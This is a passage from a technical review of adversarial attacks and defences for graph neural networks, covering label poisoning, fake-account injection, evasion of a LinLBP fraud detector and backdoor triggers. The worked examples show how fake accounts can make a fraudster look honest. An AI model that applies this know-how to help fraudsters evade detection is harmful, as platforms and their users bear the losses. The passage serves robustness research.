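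The vote may withstand more poisoning than its certificate guarantees. When Gosch and colleagues computed poisoned edges against a single GCN and used them on an ensemble of 800 classifiers, the ensemble's accuracy hardly changed. But those edges weren't designed to defeat a vote, and the paper describes attacks on the vote itself as an open problem.

The method also assumes that the node features are clean, so it doesn't cover t's owner posting less. It doesn't cover fake accounts either. The self-training depends on linked nodes sharing a class. On artificial graphs, it began to help when about 60% of edges joined nodes of the same class and worked well above 70%. In Cora, 81% of edges do.

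### Changing labels instead of test nodes

Label poisoning differs from the attack that transductive learning makes possible, because the owner of a test account controls none of the training labels. To flip labels, the attacker needs some influence over the company's records of known fraudsters and honest customers, for instance by filing false reports. Label flipping works equally well if the test accounts join the graph only after training.

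Unlike false edges, false labels can affect a GCN's predictions only by changing the weights it learns in training. Flipping a label after training has no effect until the operator retrains, so a label attack on a GCN cannot be an evasion attack.

A defence against label poisoning can use the graph as evidence about the labels. Bissessur, Bal and Muehlebach (2026), in *Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning*, assume that the attacker changes only training labels and leaves the edges and features clean. Their method, CoLAT, trains a second network to give linked nodes similar embeddings if their labels agree and different embeddings if they don't. CoLAT then scores each labelled node by how poorly it fits with its neighbours. At each step, it relabels the k worst-scoring nodes, giving each the label with the lowest probability under the current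 classifier, and continues training.

They tested CoLAT against two published attacks. NTK uses an approximation of a very wide network to choose which labels to flip between two classes, and SMulti can flip labels among several classes. The table gives a GCN's accuracy on correctly labelled test nodes, first without a defence and then with CoLAT.

| Graph | Clean labels | NTK, 10% flipped | NTK, 30% flipped | SMulti, 10% flipped | SMulti, 30% flipped |
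|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 82.7% → 83.8% | 64.7% → 77.7% | 46.3% → 53.4% | 66.7% → 78.8% | 35.6% → 67.4% |
| Citeseer | 74.1% → 74.2% | 67.2% → 72.9% | 33.2% → 42.9% | 67.4% → 71.4% | 41.0% → 59.4% |
| Pubmed | 79.4% → 81.7% | 69.4% → 77.1% | 35.2% → 76.4% | 74.3% → 78.4% | 49.9% → 71.1% |

CoLAT also usually did better than four other defences, but with 20% of labels flipped by SMulti on Citeseer, it reached 62.0% while PIGNN reached 69.8%. Neither attack was designed with CoLAT in mind, so these results have the same weakness as purification tests in which the attacker ignores the defence.

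The improvement doesn't come mainly from recovering the clean labels. In one run on Cora-ML, the attacker had flipped 28 labels. CoLAT restored 10 of them, changed 7 to other wrong classes and left 11 alone, but it also flipped 13 correct labels. By this count, 31 labels were wrong instead of 28, yet accuracy rose by 12 points. Training on labels that keep changing probably stops the model from relying too much on any one of them. In a separate test, Bissessur and colleagues used the same scores to correct the labels once, before training. With 20% of the labels flipped by NTK, this gained about 1 point, compared with 13 for the full method.

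CoLAT needs edges that the attacker hasn't touched. If someone has rewired the graph, a correct label may disagree with the labels of its node's false neighbours, and the method would treat it as suspicious. An operator who doubts the labels can also recheck them by hand, which isn't practical for edges. In these experiments, Cora-ML has only about 280 training labels to check, whereas checking its edges would mean going through nearly 8,000 citations and looking for any that are missing.

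## Whether real graphs, models and attackers fit the argument

The argument from transductive learning assumes that the attacker's targets are in the training graph and that the operator trains on the current graph before predicting. A researcher using Cora can design the experiment so that both assumptions hold. In a live social network, whether they hold depends on how quickly new accounts arrive, how often the company retrains and which parts of the graph an outsider can change.

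### Graphs that gain nodes every day

*Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* defends its setting, in which attackers inject nodes after training, with the example of an academic network. The network gains papers daily, so a model has to classify papers that didn't exist when it was trained. A company that checks every account within a minute of registration also has to classify nodes its model hasn't seen. However often the company retrains, it can't have trained on the new account, so an attacker who gives that account a misleading profile is carrying out an evasion attack.

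The objection holds for a new node's first prediction, but evasion may not be the main threat after that. An operator can retrain every night even if the model can handle new nodes without retraining. An account that is new on Monday may then be in the training graph on Tuesday. As the graph grows, each new node goes through a period of exposure to evasion, and the retraining schedule determines how long that period lasts.

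Growth also affects which changes an attacker can realistically make. Many experiments on Cora allow the attacker to delete citations, which would be hard in practice because a published paper's reference list rarely changes. But an attacker can carry out node injection by publishing new papers that cite old ones.

Zheng and colleagues trace the injection scenario to the KDD Cup 2020 and consider it more realistic than changing existing nodes, which requires authority over them. They also say that in the most common real-world case, the operator has already trained and deployed the model and keeps its design secret, so attackers are limited to evasion. They cite no evidence from operators for this claim. In their benchmark, the model trains on 60% of the nodes, and the attacker's targets come from the 30% that appear only at test time. The attacker knows the graph and the training labels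 and can query the model a limited number of times.

However, attackers can inject nodes for poisoning as well as for evasion. Zheng and colleagues' own list of attacks includes AFGSM, which injects nodes before training, and two methods that inject them afterwards. Even the KDD Cup made the test nodes available during training. Fake accounts may well be the most realistic way to attack a social network, but that is equally a reason to study how they could be used for poisoning.

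*Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* also argues that real operators are unlikely to train on heavily poisoned data. In one experiment, a two-layer GCN trained for 1,000 rounds on Cora with random labels still reached nearly 100% accuracy on the training nodes, so an operator couldn't tell from training accuracy that the data were corrupt.

This seems to count against the paper's conclusion, because operators who can't tell that their data are corrupt may train on them. The experiment also corrupts labels, which an attacker who can only send friend requests doesn't control. A GCN with 23,000 weights can easily memorise a few hundred labels, right or wrong.

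### Friend requests and access to the training system

*Task and Model Agnostic Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks* calls evasion easier to launch because bots can send friend requests without access to Facebook's training model. In the paper's own evasion attack, TANDIS, the attacker doesn't know the model, the labels or even the task, and tries only to change which nodes are near the target.

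The measure of success is the Jaccard distance between the target's old and new neighbourhoods,

1 − (number of nodes in both) / (number of nodes in either)

If an account has four friends and the attacker replaces two of them, the old and new sets share two accounts out of six in total, so the distance for direct friends is 1 − 2/6 = 0.67. Finding the best changes for larger neighbourhoods is computationally hard. TANDIS therefore uses embeddings in place of the exact distance and trains a network by reinforcement learning to predict which edge changes will distort a neighbourhood most.

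When the model's weights were fixed, one edge change per target lowered a GCN's accuracy on Cora by 19.2% of its original value, and five changes lowered it by 42.5%. GraphSAGE lost 2.6% with one change and 14.5% with five. In link prediction, GNNGuard lost more accuracy than the standard models. The paper suggests that this is because GNNGuard was designed to resist poisoning, and that such defences may not protect against evasion.

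None of this makes poisoning harder to launch, because the same friend requests poison Facebook's next model if its training graph includes them. TANDIS also chooses edges without labels, so an attacker could make the same changes before training, although the paper doesn't test how much damage they do after retraining.

Jiang, He and colleagues (2022), in *Camouflaged Poisoning Attack on Graph Neural Networks*, design a poisoning attack for outsiders who can only use the public site. They accept that breaking into a company's server or other people's accounts is close to impossible in practice, and propose registering fake accounts instead. Their fake nodes have to meet three conditions:

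1. Their features follow nearly the same distribution as those of genuine nodes.
2. Their edges are about as sparse as those in the original graph.
3. They number less than 1% of the graph's nodes.

To meet the first condition, Jiang and colleagues use a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces fake nodes and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The attacker also chooses the edges so that the fake nodes' messages mislead the model trained on them.

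The attack is described as needing no access to the training data, which is true only in the sense that the attacker doesn't need permission to change existing records. Registering accounts is easy, but choosing good features and edges for them takes information. The attacker has to see what genuine accounts' features look like to imitate them. The method also uses gradients from the victim model, which an outsider would have to estimate with a surrogate.

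### How soon a fake account enters training

Suppose a company deletes a fake account 30 days after it is registered, and retrains its model every 7 days on the current graph. If the attacker registers the account at a random time, the next training run comes 3.5 days later on average. For the remaining 26.5 days, or 88% of the account's existence, the company uses a model trained on a graph that includes the account.

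More generally, let L be the account's lifetime and R the time between training runs. The average share of its life that the account spends in the training graph is

1 − R/(2L) if R ≤ L, and L/(2R) if R > L

The second formula gives a lower result because some accounts disappear before any training run includes them. The table shows how much the result depends on the two numbers.

| Account's lifetime | Daily retraining | Every 7 days | Every 30 days | Every 90 days |
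|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 83% | 21% | 5% | 2% |
| 30 days | 98% | 88% | 50% | 17% |
| 365 days | almost 100% | 99% | 96% | 88% |

These figures assume that the company starts using each new model immediately. If preparing a model takes two days, the 30-day account with weekly retraining spends 82% of its life under a model trained on it instead of 88%.

The calculation doesn't apply in three situations:

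- **No retraining.** If the company keeps the old weights and only updates the graph, the share is zero and every later change is evasion.
- **Filtering.** If the company excludes accounts younger than 14 days from training, the share falls to 12.5/30, or 42%. If it excludes accounts younger than 30 days, the share is zero.
- **Historical training data.** A company may train every week on last year's graph because it has finished investigating those accounts. Retraining is then frequent, but new fake accounts never enter the training graph.

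The share of an account's life spent in the training graph may also be the wrong measure. A spammer who sends all his messages on the first day cares only about the predictions made that day. With weekly retraining, his account is in the training graph for an average of 1/14 (7%) of that day. A group of accounts that slowly builds friendships for a later fraud has much more time to affect training.

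An account meant to poison the model must also pass the checks before the next training run. With weekly retraining, a model that was not trained on the account will classify it for an average of 3.5 days. If that model flags the account and the company removes it, the account cannot poison the next model. The attacker may therefore have to succeed at evasion before poisoning is possible. Even an account that enters the training graph can leave a GCN's weights unchanged if it is too far from the labelled nodes.

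### What outsiders can change

The easiest actions for attackers are useful both before and after training. The table applies to a GCN and to changes close enough in the graph to affect the target or the labelled nodes.

| Change | What the attacker needs | Can affect predictions before retraining | Can affect later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create and connect fake accounts | Registrations and accepted requests | yes | yes |
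| Change one's own friendships | An account, and consent for new links | yes | yes |
| Change friendships between strangers | Hijacked accounts or access to the company's records | yes | yes |
| Change training labels | Influence over investigations or access to the records | no | yes |

Wang and Gong (2019), in *Attacking Graph-based Classification via Manipulating the Graph Structure*, build such differences into the attacker's problem. They assign each edge change a difficulty, which is lower for linking two accounts that the attacker controls than for linking two strangers. The attacker looks for the set of changes with the lowest total difficulty that gets all the chosen fraudulent accounts classified as honest. Under a simple limit on the number of changes, both kinds of link would count the same.

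An attacker who can only add accounts may lose little by being unable to connect existing ones. *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* shows why for a network without ReLU and with fixed weights. In one layer, a new edge between a target u and another node v adds this message to u:

X_v / √((d_u + 1)(d_v + 1))

where d_u and d_v are the degrees before the attack, counting each node as its own neighbour. Suppose the attacker instead creates a node w and links it to both u and v. The new node has degree 3, so its message to u is

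X_w / √(3(d_u + 1))

The two messages are the same if X_w = √(3/(d_v + 1)) · X_v. If v has three friends, for example, d_v = 4 and the fake account's features must be v's features multiplied by 0.77. The attacker can then change X_w further to do more damage.

In a one-layer network, the attacker doesn't need v to accept a friend request. If w is linked only to u, it has degree 2, and the attacker gives it v's features multiplied by √(2/5), or about 0.63. But u still has to accept the request. The attacker must also be free to choose w's features, which isn't always possible because some, such as a ten-year history, are hard to fake on a new account.

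### Fake accounts against a fraud detector

Fraud detection systems don't always use graph neural networks. Wang and Gong report that companies have used collective classification to detect malware and fraudulent users. In this older family of methods, known fraudulent and honest accounts pass scores along their edges to the rest of the graph. Linearized loopy belief propagation, or LinLBP, is a recent version. It computes each account's score as

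p_u = q_u + w Σ p_v, summed over the neighbours v of u

Here q_u is positive for known fraudsters, negative for known honest accounts and usually zero for the rest. The method repeats the calculation until the scores stop changing and classifies accounts with a positive p_u as fraudulent. The operator chooses the edge weight w, so it isn't learned in training.

In *Attacking Graph-Based Classification without Changing Existing Connections*, Xu, Du and Zeng (2020) attack LinLBP by adding fake accounts without changing any edges between existing accounts. The fake accounts have to look honest before they can help a fraudulent account connected to them.

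Suppose, for example, that w = 0.1 and an unlabelled fraudster t has one friend, a known fraudster with q = 0.4. The score of t settles at 0.040, so the method classifies t correctly. The attacker then creates five fake accounts and links each to t and to five known honest accounts with q = −0.4. No honest account is linked to more than one fake. The operator is suspicious of new accounts and gives each fake a starting score of 0.1.

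The honest friends pull each fake account's score down to about −0.107. Together, the fakes lower t's score to −0.013, so the method now classifies t as honest. If each fake had only one honest friend, its score would remain positive and it would make t look more suspicious.

Xu and colleagues tested the attack on a graph of Enron email addresses and a Facebook friendship graph. The original graphs contained only normal accounts, so earlier researchers had created the fraudulent half by copying normal nodes and their edges. The attacker had 100 targets and could give each existing node at most 20 new links. On Enron, 90 fake nodes with up to 40 links each were enough to get every fake and every target classified as honest. On Facebook, where nodes had 44 neighbours on average compared with 11 on Enron, the attack hid at most about half of the targets.

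The attacker doesn't need complete information. With a wrong guess for w and only 40% of the known labels, 50 fake nodes still hid about 80% of the targets on Enron. But the attack is large relative to its goal. Hiding every target takes almost one fake node per target, and each fake node has far more links than a typical node.

The usual division between evasion and poisoning is hard to apply here. When the operator reruns LinLBP on the current graph, the weight w stays fixed, as in evasion, but the fake accounts change how the known labels spread, as in poisoning. Much the same is true of label propagation. For such methods, the attacker doesn't have to wait for retraining, only for the next update of the scores.

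### Backdoors need changes at both times

The backdoor attacks mentioned earlier also combine the two, but in separate steps. The attacker attaches a small pattern of nodes, called a trigger, to some labelled nodes before training and to a target node afterwards. Both steps are needed because the model learns to respond to the trigger during training, and it behaves normally on the target unless the trigger is attached.

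This differs from the attack by Erdogan and colleagues that uses half its budget before training and half afterwards. Either half of that attack can do damage on its own.

Most earlier backdoor attacks also changed the labels of the training nodes that carried triggers. In *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks*, Zhang, Ma and Dai (2026) argue that this is often unrealistic, because a company such as Twitter stores its fake-account labels in a protected system. They study attackers who can add triggers but can't change labels. A fraudster would attach triggers to accounts the company already knows are honest, and later attach one to a fraudulent account.

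They first tested four existing attacks on Pubmed under this restriction. One already left labels unchanged, and they adapted the other three to do the same. With 100 poisoned training nodes, the attacks succeeded in 22% to 71% of cases, while accuracy on nodes without triggers stayed at about 85%. Using 300 poisoned nodes raised no attack's success rate by more than one percentage point.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the poor results to the correct labels. An account known to be honest usually has friends who also look honest, so the model can classify it correctly without learning anything from the trigger. On Cora, trigger nodes made up only 12% to 42% of the three nodes that mattered most to the model's predictions, depending on the attack.

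Their own method, BA-Logic, therefore places triggers on labelled nodes that a model trained on the clean graph finds difficult. It scores each labelled node v in the target class y by

U(v) = 1 − p(y|v) − Σ p(c|v) ln p(c|v), summed over all classes c

where the last term, with its minus sign, is the entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty. With two classes, an honest account that the model considers 95% likely to be honest gets a score of 0.25, while one it considers 50% likely gets 1.19. BA-Logic would choose the second account. It then trains a small network to produce triggers that both lead to the target class and matter more to the prediction than the genuine neighbours. The paper reports higher success rates than earlier attacks under the same restriction.

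In these experiments, the test nodes are absent during training, so the poisoning step doesn't rely on transductive learning. It only requires the attacker to attach triggers to labelled nodes before the operator trains the model. With weekly retraining, an attacker could attach the first triggers one week and use the backdoor the next. If the company removed those triggers and retrained from scratch, the attacker would have to start again.

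### Attacks in experiments and attacks on deployed systems

People manipulated graphs for profit long before graph neural networks existed. Owners of link farms create web pages that link to one another to raise their search rankings, and sellers buy fake reviews to make their products look popular. Both add false nodes or edges to data that a company collects from the public. These practices show that attackers have the motive and the means to put false data into a graph, but not that attackers can predict how a trained model will respond.

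The evidence about graph neural networks comes mainly from simulations. Xu and colleagues write that attacks with fake accounts "happen every day", but they measured their own attack on stored graphs with artificial fraudsters. Wang and Gong come closer to a real case by including a large Twitter graph with real fraudulent accounts, but they chose and made the edge changes themselves, so their experiment doesn't show what the owners of those accounts had done.

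None of the attack papers discussed so far documents a confirmed poisoning of a deployed graph neural network. This is weak evidence that such attacks don't happen, because an operator may not notice that false edges have changed a model's weights, and a company that does notice has little reason to publish it. A fake account that helped poison a model may also look like ordinary spam in the company's records.

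This literature also contains little evidence about how operators run their models. *Task and Model Agnostic Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks* cites work at Pinterest and Uber Eats as examples of industrial use, but we can't infer how often an operator retrains a system from the fact that it is deployed. Zheng and colleagues give no retraining schedules to support their claim that deployed models mostly face evasion. An operator could settle the question for a particular system by checking when a new account first receives a prediction, when it first enters the training graph, and when a model trained on that graph goes into use.
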